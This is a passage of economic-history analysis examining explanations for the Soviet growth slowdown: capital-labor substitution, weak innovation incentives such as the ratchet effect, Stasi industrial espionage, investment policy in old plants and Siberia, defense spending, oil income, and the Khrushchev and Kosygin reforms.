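The main objection is that the estimates imply implausible returns on capital. Ofer reports Bergson's finding that, on Weitzman-style estimates, the yearly return fell from between 38 and 199 percent in 1950 to 6 percent in 1969. The implied share of capital in Soviet industry was 80 percent in 1950 and 27 percent in 1978. The early figures are far above the usual assumptions of a 12 percent return and a share of about one-third.

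At a return of 199 percent, a factory pays for itself in six months. The Soviet Union invested about 14 percent of its GNP in 1950. If the whole economy had earned 199 percent on that, investment alone would have raised output by about 28 percent a year, but GNP was growing by less than 6 percent. Industry may have earned more than the rest of the economy, but not by enough to make the top of the range possible. The bottom of the range is less implausible. At 38 percent, investment would have added about 5 points a year, nearly all of the actual growth. A country rebuilding after a war can earn high returns for a while, because repairing one bridge or power station may bring many other assets back into use.

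Ofer thinks it reasonable that returns to capital fell, but not so sharply or to such a low level. The capital share of 0.08 for the 1980s raises the same doubt. Ofer's figures for investment and capital growth suggest that the capital stock was by then worth four or five years of output, so another 100 rubles of capital would have added about 2 rubles a year. The state would then have been putting about a third of GNP, at constant prices, into investment that added almost nothing to output. That could happen under central planning, but it would mean that the planners' decision to accept slower capital growth from 1976 reduced output very little. With a fixed share of 0.4, the loss would have been about five times as large.

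As a compromise, Bergson assumed a return on capital of 12 or 6 percent rather than estimating it, and recalculated the residual with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. His figures, which Ofer reproduces, leave out most services and give the growth of the residual in percent a year.

| Period | 12% return, σ = 1 | 12% return, σ = 0.5 | 6% return, σ = 1 | 6% return, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
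| 1950–60 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1960–70 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970–75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

When the elasticity drops from 1 to 0.5, the fall in the residual shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.9 with a 12 percent return, and from 3.6 points to 1.3 with a 6 percent return. Harder substitution therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds or more of the apparent decline in productivity growth. Some decline remains, which seems more believable than perfectly steady progress, though Bergson chose the elasticity and the returns himself.

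Weitzman also argued from plausibility. In 1983 he pointed out that under the Cobb-Douglas approach, the residual in industry fell from 5 or 6 percent a year in the early 1950s to about 1 percent in the late 1970s. He found that hard to accept, partly because Soviet leaders paid far more attention to efficiency in the later years. This argument is weaker than Bergson's because, as the reforms of 1965 show, attention to efficiency did not guarantee improvement. By 1983 Weitzman was also claiming less than he had in 1970. He wanted a low elasticity to "share some of" the blame that other economists had put entirely on the residual.

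### Why machines did not replace workers

There is direct evidence that much Soviet capital lacked workers. Popov cites an estimate by a Gosplan specialist that in the late 1980s about a quarter of the capital stock in industry had no one to operate it. A quarter of the jobs in the main production shops of industrial plants were vacant, and in machine-building plants up to 45 percent were. Machine-building had 63 workers for every 100 machines. It had about two and a half times as many machines as American machine-building, and each ran for about half as many hours a year. Industrial equipment worked an average of 1.54 shifts a day in 1960 and 1.35 in 1985. Managers liked to hoard workers and may have overstated their vacancies, but that would not explain why they ran fewer shifts.

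Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, reaches a related result by splitting Soviet technical change into changes in labor efficiency and changes in capital efficiency. Labor efficiency grew strongly for most of the postwar period and moved closer to the American level. Buildings and other structures drove a decline in capital efficiency. Kukić hypothesizes that labor shortages and poor investment policy left the country with a large stock of idle, unfinished structures.

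Idle machines and buildings do not explain why the country kept adding capital that needed workers it did not have. The estimates by Weitzman and by Easterly and Fischer measure how hard it was to replace labor with capital, but they do not explain the difficulty. Easterly and Fischer acknowledged this and asked whether central planning was the reason. An elasticity of 0.4 summarizes how output responded to the machines that Soviet planners chose to build, and other machines might have given a higher figure. Popov notes that some recent growth theories allow capital, broadly defined to include skills and organization, to replace labor almost without limit. He attributes the low Soviet elasticity to planners who kept building new plants while the equipment in the old ones aged.

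The CES estimates also assume that technical progress raises the productivity of capital and labor in the same proportion. The American economists Moses Abramovitz and Paul David criticized this assumption in 1973 in work on other data. Progress can instead favor capital, for example when a new machine does a job that used to need three people. The returns to capital then fall more slowly, and part of technology's contribution appears in capital's share instead of the residual. Ofer doubts that the Soviet Union had much progress of this kind, because with a residual growing by 2 percent a year, output would have grown faster than it did.

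If so, what the Soviet Union lacked was labor-saving technology. Ofer reports economist Vladimir Kontorovich's argument that new Soviet equipment contained too little labor-saving innovation, so investment kept creating jobs with no one to fill them. Fast capital growth would have been far less of a problem if the new machines had needed fewer operators. On this argument, the low elasticity of substitution was itself largely a result of weak research and development, so the difficulty of replacing labor with capital and the failure to innovate are not rival explanations.

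Weitzman came close to accepting this. In 1983 he wrote that poor investment policy and unsuccessful research and development must share the blame for slow growth, and that, whichever diagnosis was right, the only way to reverse the slowdown was to rely much more heavily on technological change. Bergson had long favored the same remedy, but Soviet enterprises had little to gain from adopting new technology.

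## The view that planned firms had little reason to innovate

By the 1980s the Soviet Union probably spent a larger share of its GNP on research and development than the United States did, Ofer reports, and it employed more scientists and technicians. Most specialists think this effort achieved little because, under the rules of central planning, adopting new methods was not worth the risk for factory managers. Joseph Berliner, an American economist, worked out this argument in detail, and János Kornai and Stanisław Gomulka, economists from Hungary and Poland, found similar problems in Eastern Europe.

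According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, the historian of science Loren Graham argues in his 2013 history of Russian innovation that Russia, before and under communism, was unusually good at creating new ideas but unusually bad at putting them to wide use. Soviet leaders knew about the problem. Schroeder's *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* (1989) quotes Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, as saying that enterprises shied away from innovation "as the Devil shies away from incense".

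### Research without adoption

Most Soviet research took place in institutes that belonged to the academies of science or to an industrial ministry. These institutes had little contact with the factories that would use their work, and a ministry often chose a factory to make a new product only after the institute had finished designing it. Some design offices earned bonuses based on the number of designs they produced, which encouraged trivial ones. An inventor who took out a patent got a single payment, capped at a low amount, and no exclusive right to the invention. According to Schroeder, new technology typically took more than twice as long to reach production as in the West, and as a result much of it was already obsolete by then.

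Moving researchers into the factories did not solve the problem, because managers under pressure to meet their output targets used the research staff for ordinary production. From 1968 the government tried a compromise, the science-production association, which put an institute and several factories under one management. About 200 of these existed by the end of the 1970s. Ofer judges the results mixed at best.

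The most careful evidence on technology levels comes from University of Birmingham researchers who compared the Soviet Union with Western countries in eight key technologies. In 1977 they reported that the gap had not narrowed substantially overall and had clearly widened in computers, electronics and advanced chemicals. In a follow-up five years later, one of them, Ronald Amann, suggested that Soviet innovation succeeded where government support was strong and stable, costs were low, and the product needed only modest research and little cooperation with other industries. Eight technologies are a small sample, and comparing their levels does not establish why the Soviet Union lagged.

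Graham's claim that Russians invented a great deal can be true even though the study described earlier traced almost all Soviet technologies to foreign sources. That study looked at technologies that had reached production. If factories rarely adopted Soviet ideas, most of the methods in use would be foreign however many ideas the institutes had. Foreign technology was also easier to put into production, since the government could buy a whole plant abroad instead of persuading the manager of an existing one to adopt a new method.

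### One manager's decision

In Schroeder's account, managers earned a sizable bonus for meeting their target, lost it for even a small shortfall, and gained only a little for exceeding it. As an invented example, suppose a factory makes 12,000 pumps a year, exactly its target, and its manager learns of a process that would raise output by 10 percent. The manager's bonus is 30 percent of a year's salary at the target and nothing below it, plus 1 percent of salary for every 120 pumps above it.

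Installing the process stops the production line for a month. The factory makes 11,000 pumps that year, and the manager and workers lose their whole bonuses. Output could easily fall further, because workers need retraining and the process may need materials that the plan has not allocated to the factory or has reserved for the military.

In the second year the factory makes 13,200 pumps, and the manager's bonus rises to 40 percent. If the target stayed at 12,000, three such years would make up for the lost bonus, and every later year would bring a gain. But planners based new targets on past output. They raise the factory's target to 13,200, and the bonus falls back to 30 percent. The manager must now produce 1,200 more pumps a year for the same reward, and is 20 percent of a year's salary worse off than if the factory had never changed its process. Managers hold back because good performance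 this year raises next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite Weitzman's 1976 work for the point that it is inherent in planning.

The effect is weaker if planners raise the target gradually. Suppose that each year they close a fraction λ (lambda) of the gap between output and target. The extra bonus is 10 points in the second year, 10 × (1−λ) in the third, and so on, which adds up to:

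*10 + 10 × (1−λ) + 10 × (1−λ)² + … = 10/λ*

If planners close the whole gap at once (λ = 1), the manager gains 10 points in total, against 30 lost during installation. If they close half of the remaining gap each year, the manager gains 20. The manager comes out ahead only if planners close less than a third of the remaining gap each year, and then only after many years in the same job.

Soviet pricing also discouraged managers from introducing new products. The state priced a new product at cost plus the usual markup, then left the price unchanged for years. Suppose an old pump cost 100 rubles to make when it was new and the state set its price at 110. After years of mass production it costs only 80, so the factory earns 30 rubles on each one. An improved pump that costs 100 rubles to make would also sell for 110, and would earn 10. Managers found it more profitable to keep making the old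 product, or to change it slightly and register it as new so that they could charge more.

In a market economy the manager might install the new process anyway, for fear that a competitor would do it first. A Soviet manager had no competitors to fear, because the plan assigned customers to each factory and shortages made those customers take whatever they could get. Berliner called the threat from competitors the "invisible foot", and thought its absence did more harm to innovation than the absence of Adam Smith's invisible hand.

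The factory did not need the savings from a better process either. If it lost money year after year, the banks and its ministry paid its bills or wrote off its debts. Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses has little reason to cut costs. Soviet law allowed bankruptcy, but in practice it posed no threat.

The state paid for a firm's failures, which could have encouraged risk-taking, but it did not protect the manager's bonus, which depended on output. Wasting materials had little effect on the bonus, while stopping the line for a month cut it sharply. The manager also did not own the factory and could not profit if its value rose. Berliner concluded that innovation was less risky in the Soviet Union than in a market economy, but that its rewards were lower by a much wider margin.

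Managers sometimes innovated on their own, usually to cope with shortages, and only if they could hide it from the planners. The pump manager might install the process bit by bit and report 12,100 pumps a year instead of 13,200. The factory would then have a reserve for bad months, but the rest of the economy would get very few extra pumps.

### Why better bonuses did not solve the problem

One remedy is to pay managers more for innovating. Dearden, Ickes and Samuelson (1990), in *To Innovate or Not to Innovate*, modeled why this is expensive in hierarchies generally. In their model, the superior cannot observe how hard managers work or whether they adopt an innovation. The superior also cannot tell which jobs are more productive and deals with the same managers repeatedly, so the ratchet effect arises. Under these conditions, each further increase in the speed at which an innovation spreads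 costs the superior more than the last.

The argument is roughly that a manager with an easy job can make it look hard by not adopting a new process. Adopting it would reveal that the job is easy and lead to higher targets, so the manager wants compensation in advance. A bonus large enough to persuade managers with hard jobs to adopt the process also overpays those with easy ones. Planners who take these costs into account will accept slower adoption than the technology alone would justify, even if they make no mistakes.

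The Soviet government tried several remedies. New rules in 1973 set targets for the share of high-quality products, most of them new, in enterprises' output. They also let ministries compensate enterprises for bonuses lost while mastering a new product or technique, which is the loss in the pump example. Schroeder reports that enterprises behaved much as before, and suspects that frequent changes in the rules made managers even more cautious. The authorities also moved highly productive employees from job to job. Employees who expect to move have less reason to fear a higher target, but moving them wastes what they learned about the old job.

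Hungary went further in 1968, when it abolished compulsory output targets, told firms to find their own customers and suppliers, and tied their success to profit. If output targets and the ratchet effect had been the main obstacle, innovation should have improved noticeably, but after a dozen years there had been no breakthrough. The state still controlled much of the country's research and investment, and firms still put their effort into bargaining with officials. Hungary's experience suggests that soft budget constraints and the lack of competition mattered at least as much as the targets, although the reform was incomplete and other features of the economy may also have held back innovation.

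### Copying and inventing

These incentives alone do not explain a slowdown because, as Popov pointed out, planning was much the same in the fast-growing 1950s. Supporters of this view also need to explain why poor incentives did more harm later. One explanation is that an economy far behind the technology frontier (the best methods in use anywhere) can grow by copying those methods, while an economy close to the frontier has to invent. Planners can order copying because they can see which foreign methods work and build plants that use them. Invention depends much more on people lower down trying things that may fail.

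Zhuravskaya and colleagues trace this argument to the growth theory of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. A simplified formula shows how it works:

*productivity growth = c × (F − A)/A + i*

Here *A* is the country's productivity and *F* is productivity at the frontier. The rate *c* is the share of the gap between them that the country closes each year by copying, and *i* is the growth it gets from its own inventions. Suppose *c* is 1 percent and *i* is zero. At a quarter of the frontier level, the gap is three times the country's productivity, so copying adds 3 percent a year. At half the frontier level, copying adds only 1 percent.

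If the frontier advances by 1.5 percent a year, this country stops catching up at 40 percent of the frontier level, where the gap is one and a half times its own productivity and copying adds 1.5 percent a year. If its own inventions added another 1 percent a year, it would reach 67 percent. Its productivity growth therefore slows as it catches up, even though its incentives have not changed. In 1983 Berliner expected something similar for the Soviet Union, which he thought would always lag behind the leaders in technology.

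South Korea changed its institutions as it got closer to the frontier. After a financial crisis in 1998, the government increased competition, and productivity grew faster, especially in industries that a few large conglomerates had dominated. Aghion and two co-authors documented this in 2021 and interpret it as a shift from growth through investment to growth through innovation.

The argument fits the Soviet Union only partly, because in 1970 the country was still far enough behind to have plenty to copy. Under the formula, a country that stops catching up also keeps growing as fast as the frontier, but the Soviet bloc lost ground. By Schroeder's rough measure, output per worker in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe fell from 56 percent of the level in the major Western economies and Japan in 1960 to about half in 1987. So *c* must have fallen, which means that the Soviet Union became worse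 at copying.

### The growing complexity of the economy

One explanation for that decline is that central planning becomes harder as an economy develops. Ofer describes this argument, which Bergson and others made. Planners could run a simple economy with few products and clear priorities reasonably well. As products and their possible combinations multiplied, the information and coordination that planners needed grew much faster than the economy.

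If an economy makes 100 products and any of them may be an input to any other, planners have to consider up to 9,900 possible flows. With 200 products there are 39,800, so doubling the number of products roughly quadruples the work. Advanced products also need more kinds of parts, and a single missing part can stop production. If each kind of part has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, a machine with ten kinds has all of them on time about 60 percent of the time. With thirty kinds, this falls to 21 percent. This encouraged factories to hoard supplies and make their own spare parts, which took workers and materials away from their main products.

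The argument would explain why the Soviet Union lagged further behind in electronics and computers, which need many precise parts from many suppliers. Ofer reports that most specialists think planners' growing experience outweighed the growing complexity at first, but that complexity came to outweigh experience at some point in the decades before he wrote. Nobody seems to have measured when this happened or how much it slowed growth.

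Research in the Soviet archives since 1991 also complicates the argument. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that comprehensive final plans often appeared late or never, and that plans for different sectors contradicted one another. Officials corrected the plans along the way. If planners never solved the full coordination problem, the economy could not have slowed simply because the calculations became too large for them. Complexity could still have done harm by causing more frequent shortages and more bargaining over supplies, but probably gradually. Like diminishing returns, it therefore cannot account for the abrupt drop around 1973.

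### East German industrial espionage

East Germany, which had a planned economy like the Soviet one, provides the best statistical evidence on how well such an economy could use foreign technology. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany responded with industrial espionage. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, recruited engineers and other employees of West German companies as informants. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the Stasi's records to estimate the value of the stolen information.

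A working-paper version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* by Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method. The records list 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, each with its date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to industries, then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that received more information, controlling for each industry's research effort and initial gap.

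The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were going to improve anyway. To address this, the study includes one test that counts only information from informants already active at the start of the period, and another that uses the sudden loss of informants. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the basic estimate. The espionage also did not predict changes in the productivity gap between West Germany and other advanced economies, which had no access to the stolen information.

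The 2020 study concluded that without espionage, East German TFP relative to West German TFP would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the American Economic Association's short summary of the study, expresses this as a productivity gain of about 15 percent, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version found a much smaller effect, estimating that the average gap of 189 percent in 1989 would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. The existence of a productivity gain from espionage is therefore much better established than its size.

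These results count against the strongest version of the incentive argument, in which planned factories adopt hardly any new technology. East German industry evidently used much of what the Stasi stole, but this did not close the gap. In electronics, the 2017 version puts the gap in 1989 at 416 percent, compared with an estimated 562 percent without espionage.

Two other results may explain why copying was not enough. Industries already close to West German levels gained the most, although the formula above gives the largest gains to those furthest behind. This is probably because a factory needs skilled engineers and good equipment to use an advanced design, so the weakest industries could copy least. Espionage also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the Stasi's program failed because of this crowding out and because secrecy conflicts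 with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson accept that the program weakened domestic research but consider it a success overall.

Some East German firms were also strong in their own right. The optics maker Carl Zeiss split after the Second World War into a West German company at Oberkochen and an East German enterprise at Jena. Glitz and Meyersson cite research that compared the two and judged the Jena firm's achievements remarkable. Zeiss was already famous before the split, so it is not a typical example. East Germany was also probably better placed than the Soviet Union to copy Western technology, since its engineers shared a language with the companies the Stasi spied on.

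### Space, nuclear weapons and mathematics

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, built nuclear weapons soon after the United States, and produced many leading mathematicians. Graham treats space, nuclear technology and software as exceptions that support his argument. Space and nuclear projects received very generous funding during the Cold War and have declined since. Software grew quickly because of heavy Cold War investment in mathematics and because reforms after 1991 exposed it to competition and foreign trade.

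Top-priority projects avoided most of the obstacles that the pump manager faced. Ofer describes how military research got the best staff and facilities, reliable supplies, higher rewards and a more flexible organization. Much of the work took place in new plants, which had no routine production to interrupt. Soviet weapons designers also had to compete with the United States. In the 1930s the authorities even introduced competition into research on steam power for aircraft. Mathematics avoided these obstacles because it needs few supplies and factories can use its results without stopping production.

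Priority treatment could not work for the whole economy, because giving some projects the best people and materials means taking them from others. The center directly ran only about a quarter of the projects involving major new technologies and left the rest to ministries and lower authorities. Because of military secrecy, civilian industry got almost no benefit from military inventions. Ofer thinks the military itself eventually suffered, because it depended more and more on civilian technology.

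Priority did not remove all the incentive problems either. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe research on the army's quality inspectors in weapons factories. The army needed the weapons, so the inspectors could not reject every substandard one. Instead, they agreed to overstate the quantity produced in return for better quality, at the expense of the central government.

### The evidence that poor incentives caused the slowdown

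There is strong evidence that Soviet managers had little reason to innovate, because the rules on targets, bonuses and prices are well documented and Soviet leaders complained about the results for decades. The evidence that this caused the slowdown is much weaker. Zhuravskaya and colleagues write in their survey that there is no systematic evidence, apart from case studies, on how well Soviet research and development performed, especially after the war, or on whether a lack of innovation contributed to stagnation. They know of no quantitative research that uses data on individual firms or inventors.

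They nevertheless report that in both older and newer studies, the most likely cause of the stagnation is the lack of reform and the failure to reward innovation and productivity growth. That judgment rests on economic theory, descriptions of how enterprises worked, and the overall fall in productivity growth, but other explanations also predict that fall. A direct test would compare enterprises, for example to see whether those whose targets rose fastest after a good year were the slowest to adopt new processes. The data may exist, since Soviet officials recorded almost everything they did and economists have studied only a small part of the archives.

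## The view that planners and leaders invested badly

Several economists blame the slowdown on decisions made at the center about which plants to build, where to build them, how much to spend on weapons, and when to abandon a reform. These decisions are easier to see in the statistics than the choices of individual managers. If bad decisions caused the slowdown, a planned economy might have avoided it by choosing differently. But planners worked under constant shortages and yearly targets, and some of their mistakes were probably very hard to avoid.

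### New plants and old machines

Popov argues that Soviet planners built too many new plants and replaced too little worn-out equipment. Replacing equipment usually means stopping production, which threatens the year's output target, as the pump manager found. Building a new plant doesn't interrupt production, and it also seems to add more output. Suppose an old machine makes 100 parts a day and a new one makes 150. Replacing the old machine adds 50 parts a day, while putting the new one in a new building adds 150, as long as someone is free to operate it. If the operator has to come from the old machine, the gain is still only 50, and the country has also paid for a building.

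Planners knew that labor was short and could in principle have built fewer plants, but in practice they used investment to relieve whichever shortage was most urgent. If they cut new construction, the shortages worsened, and factories waiting for scarce materials ran below capacity. If they kept building, the new plants drew workers away from the old ones, and capacity again stood idle. Popov concludes that "there was no third option" under central planning.

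Popov estimates that about 30 percent of gross investment (all spending on new capital, including replacements) in Soviet industry went to replacing old capital, against 50 to 60 percent in American manufacturing. In his yearly series, the Soviet share is below 20 percent for most of the 1960s to 1980s, with brief rises toward 30 percent in 1965–67 and 1985–87. In the 1980s, Soviet industry scrapped 2 to 3 percent of its capital each year and American manufacturing 4 to 5 percent. Soviet enterprises kept repairing old equipment instead of scrapping it, at a cost equal to more than a third of annual investment. The table gives Popov's figures on the age of industrial equipment.

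| | 1970 | 1980 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age (years) | 8.3 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Share less than 5 years old (%) | 41.1 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
| Share more than 20 years old (%) | 7.8 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Average service life (years) | 24.0 | 26.9 | 26.2 |

The comparison with the United States is weaker evidence of bad investment than it appears, because a fast-growing economy needs to replace only a small part of its capital. The machines that wear out this year are the ones it bought decades ago, when it was investing much less. If investment grows by 8 percent a year and equipment lasts 25 years, replacement takes only about 15 percent of investment. If investment grows by 3 percent and equipment lasts 20 years, it takes 55 percent. Much of the gap between the Soviet and American shares could therefore come from faster Soviet growth.

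Equipment may also have aged partly because of the slowdown. If machines last 25 years, their average age is 8.6 years when investment grows by 8 percent a year, and 10.4 years when it has grown by 4 percent a year for at least 25 years. The difference is close to the increase in the table, and it arises without any change in how long enterprises kept their machines.

The long service life of equipment is better evidence for Popov. Official accounting rules assumed that industrial equipment would last 13 years, but enterprises kept it about twice as long. The vacancies described earlier, about a quarter of the jobs in the main production shops, also support his argument. Replacing a machine creates no new jobs, while building a plant creates many, so we would expect widespread vacancies if planners kept building after the labor had run out.

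### The life cycle of a planned economy

Popov thinks this habit, which he also blames for the low elasticity of substitution, gives every planned economy a life cycle of about 30 years. For the first 20 years, nearly all its plants are new and productivity rises quickly. Over the next ten years, the first plants wear out, but continued expansion makes up for the loss. After that, more than half the capital stock is in poor condition, and new plants barely offset the decline of the old ones.

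He illustrates the cycle with a simulation. In the version for a planned economy, his equations reduce to:

*growth of output = a × b × c × (1 − G₋₂₀/G)*

Here *G* is this year's investment and *G₋₂₀* is investment from 20 years ago, which is now wearing out. *a* is the share of output invested, which doubles from 5 to 10 percent in a "big push" like that of the 1930s. *c* is the share of investment that goes to replacement. *b* governs how much output new capital adds, and Popov sets it at 10. He multiplies by *c* because he assumes investment is more productive when more of it goes to replacement.

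With *c* at 6 percent, output grows by 3 percent in the year of the push. Growth climbs to 4.5 percent by the twentieth year, as new investment increasingly exceeds the small amount of capital wearing out. The next year it drops to about 3 percent, because the first plants built in the push now need replacing, and in the long run it settles at 1.8 percent. With *c* at 5 percent or less, growth eventually dies out.

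The pattern resembles the Soviet one but peaks too early, around 1950. Popov attributes the later Soviet peak to the war, since the capital stock hardly grew between 1940 and 1950. He adds that a service life of 30 years in the early period, for which there are no statistics, would give the right date even without the effect of the war.

The size of the effect is much less convincing. The slowdown appears only when the replacement share is around 5 or 6 percent, far below his own figures for the Soviet Union. At 20 percent, the same formula would give lasting growth of nearly 20 percent a year. A smaller value of *b* would fix this, but it would have to be chosen to produce the result. The simulation shows that neglecting replacement could make growth rise and then fall, but not how much of the Soviet slowdown came from it.

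Popov's claim that planners had no alternative also seems too strong. The replacement share rose after the reform of 1965 and again under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, so the center could redirect investment when it tried. But the first increase faded within a few years, which suggests the pressure to build new capacity returned.

### Re-equipping old plants

Allen also blames investment policy, but his complaint is nearly the opposite. Until surplus farm labor ran out, almost any new factory raised national output, because its workers had been producing very little on the farms. After that, growth had to come from higher output per worker, and in Allen's account the planners spent vast sums re-equipping old plants and gained little from it.

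Official statistics seem to support Allen. They put the share of investment going to the reconstruction of existing enterprises at 33 percent in 1980, 39 percent in 1985 and 50 percent in 1989. Popov distrusts these figures because the scrapping rate did not rise to match. He also found that, across 16 types of production capacity, reconstruction supplied on average only 23 percent of the capacity added between 1971 and 1989.

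Allen's and Popov's accounts may be compatible. An enterprise could take money for reconstruction, install some new machines and keep the old ones running. The spending would then be as wasteful as Allen believes, and the equipment would still age as Popov describes. Reconstruction was also an expensive way to expand if it took a third or more of investment and supplied less than a quarter of new capacity. However, the two figures cover different years, and some reconstruction was probably meant to save labor or improve quality.

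In both accounts, a better policy would have been to close the worst plants and move their workers to the best ones. Popov cites research by the economists Barry Ickes and Randi Ryterman, who described socialist industry as a system in which new enterprises opened but old ones did not close. Inefficient enterprises got fewer resources but stayed open. The state owned every factory, so it had the legal power to close them, and unlike a private owner it could have offered every worker another job. But each closure would have cut output that year in return for a gain later, and the planning system rewarded current output.

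### Investment in Siberia

The government also invested a disproportionate share of its capital in the north and east of the country. Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite Hill and Gaddy (2003) and Mikhailova (2004), who argue that a market economy would have invested much less there. Extreme cold makes construction, heating and transport more expensive, so the same investment produces less.

Using Canada, a cold country with a market economy, as a comparison, Mikhailova estimated that at least 14 million people, or about 35 percent of the population of the regions with a harsh climate, would not have settled there without planning. Canada is a reasonable but imperfect comparison, because most Canadians live near the border with the United States, their main trading partner, and Siberia has no such neighbor. The Soviet government also had military reasons to move industry east, especially during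 the German invasion.

The 14 million people were about 5 percent of the Soviet population. If living in the wrong place reduced each person's output by a fifth, national output would have been about 1 percent lower. The real loss was probably larger, because Siberian projects took more capital per person than others. Even so, badly placed cities mainly lower the level of output, and they slow growth only while planners keep investing in such places. Zhuravskaya and colleagues say only that the overinvestment "arguably" reduced growth.

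Building large permanent cities in Siberia was one of the more avoidable mistakes. The country needed the region's oil, gas and metals, but even under central planning the state could have sent crews in rotation to extract them, as mining companies in northern Canada often do.

### Defense spending

The share of Soviet GNP spent on defense rose as growth fell, and by the early 1980s it was about three times the American share. Ofer lists defense spending among the causes of the slowdown.

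A rough calculation suggests that the direct effect of higher defense spending on growth was small. Between 1970 and the early 1980s, defense spending rose from 13 percent of GNP to around 16 percent. If the state had instead invested the increase at a 12 percent return, output would have grown about 0.4 points a year faster by the end of the period. If returns had fallen to about 2 percent, as the CES estimates imply, the gain would have been less than 0.1 points. By comparison, GNP growth fell by 1.7 points between 1970–75 and 1980–85. Easterly and Fischer also found only a modest effect of defense spending, as did studies that used macroeconomic models of the Soviet economy.

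These calculations treat a ruble spent on tanks as equal to a ruble spent on anything else. Because military projects had priority, they probably took more from civilian industry than their share of GNP suggests. Allen blames much of the slowdown on the diversion of research to the military. The argument is plausible, but the effect on growth is hard to measure, and anyone who makes it has to explain why civilian innovation got worse after 1970 when the military had already had priority for decades.

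Soviet leaders could have spent less on defense. Ofer notes that the defense share fell sharply after Stalin's death in 1953 and only later began its long rise. Whether the spending was a mistake depends on what the leaders wanted. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe work by Kontorovich and Wein, who argue that Soviet leaders cared above all about military strength. If so, they may have been willing to give up some growth for it. The evidence is mixed, because they emphasized living standards in some speeches and the postwar defense figures are only estimates.

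### Oil income

Geologists found large oil fields in western Siberia in the 1960s, and world oil prices rose steeply from 1973. The Soviet Union badly needed the money because its manufactured goods were too poor in quality to sell well abroad, and collective farming had left it without the grain surplus that Russia had exported before the revolution. Oil paid for a large rise in imports. According to research that Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite, trade grew from less than 10 percent of GDP in the 1950s to about 25 percent in the 1980s.

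Oil income hid the economic decline more in living standards than in measured growth. GNP at constant prices values oil at a fixed price, so a higher oil price does not raise it, but the same barrels buy more imported grain, consumer goods and machinery. GNP growth rates for the 1970s are therefore low despite the windfall. If imported machinery also raised output, the underlying decline was somewhat worse than it appears from those rates.

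The oil windfall probably made it easier to put off reform. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe a model by Egorov, Guriev and Sonin in which a ruler can allow a freer press, which exposes officials' failures but also helps opponents organize. Rulers with plenty of resource income have less need to take that risk. Using data on many countries from 1993 to 2007, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that resource-rich dictators did allow less media freedom. The Soviet timing fits, since censorship continued while oil was expensive and Gorbachev's reforms began around the time prices collapsed.

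Cheaper oil in the 1980s worsened the slowdown but cannot have caused it, because the slowdown began while prices were rising. Cheaper oil may not have caused the final collapse either. Suesse (2019) tested whether changes in oil income helped predict later changes in the Soviet economy between 1965 and 1992, and concluded that failed policies and the breakup of the country probably mattered more.

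### Two attempts at reform

In 1957 Khrushchev abolished most of the ministries that ran the branches of industry and gave their work to more than a hundred regional councils. Just before the reform there were 52 ministries, some with hundreds of departments. Khrushchev complained that each ministry tried to make everything for itself and hauled goods long distances to do so. The councils could accept orders outside the plan and open or close enterprises, though central planning continued.

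The reform was also meant to make regional leaders compete. Ministers for steel and textiles are hard to compare, but regions that each run a mix of industries are easier to rank. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report a 2011 study by Markevich and Zhuravskaya that used data on Soviet regions before, during and after the reform. Party secretaries whose regions had faster industrial growth than others were more likely to be promoted, but only in the reform years. Growth rose in regions with a wide range of industries and fell in specialized ones. Specialized regions depended on supplies from other regions, and leaders competing for promotion had little reason to help each other.

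China, with three times the Soviet population, later used a similar system successfully with about 30 largely self-sufficient provinces. The Soviet Union might have done much better with fewer, larger regions, so the system's design was a major reason it failed.

Other decisions of the period made the economy less flexible. Khrushchev's government took over the craft cooperatives, small producers that employed more than 1.5 million people and made over 30,000 kinds of goods. Stalin had tolerated them, so central planning did not require the government to abolish them.

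The government began to take powers back from the councils at the end of 1962 and restored the ministries in 1965, after Khrushchev's fall. In a reform that same year, associated with the prime minister Alexei Kosygin, it began to judge enterprises more by sales and profit and let them keep more of what they earned. The leadership had largely wound the reform down by 1971, perhaps partly because the economy was still growing and the public was fairly quiet, so nothing forced the leaders to persist.

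### Did growth break in 1962–63?

Vinokurov and Guryanov (2025) argue in *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms* that the retreat from the regional councils did lasting damage. They use the synthetic control method, which combines other countries into a stand-in that followed the same path as the country under study before an event. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the event's effect.

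Their stand-in is about two-thirds Japan and one-third Norway. They chose the weights by matching GDP per head in the territory of the former Soviet Union in the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. They then calculated how Soviet GDP per head would have developed if it had kept following this mix. The actual and calculated figures almost coincide just after the Second World War, start to separate around 1959, and differ significantly from 1963 onward. Their preferred estimate of the loss is 12.2 percent of GDP per head, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 20.5 percent.

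Vinokurov and Guryanov connect the break to capital. From 1963 the Soviet capital stock grew more slowly than the stand-in's, although the share of output invested was rising. They suggest that investment decisions got worse once the central government took back control of them. Consistent with this, Toumanoff (1987) had found that creating the councils had no significant effect on growth, while restoring the ministries slowed it considerably.

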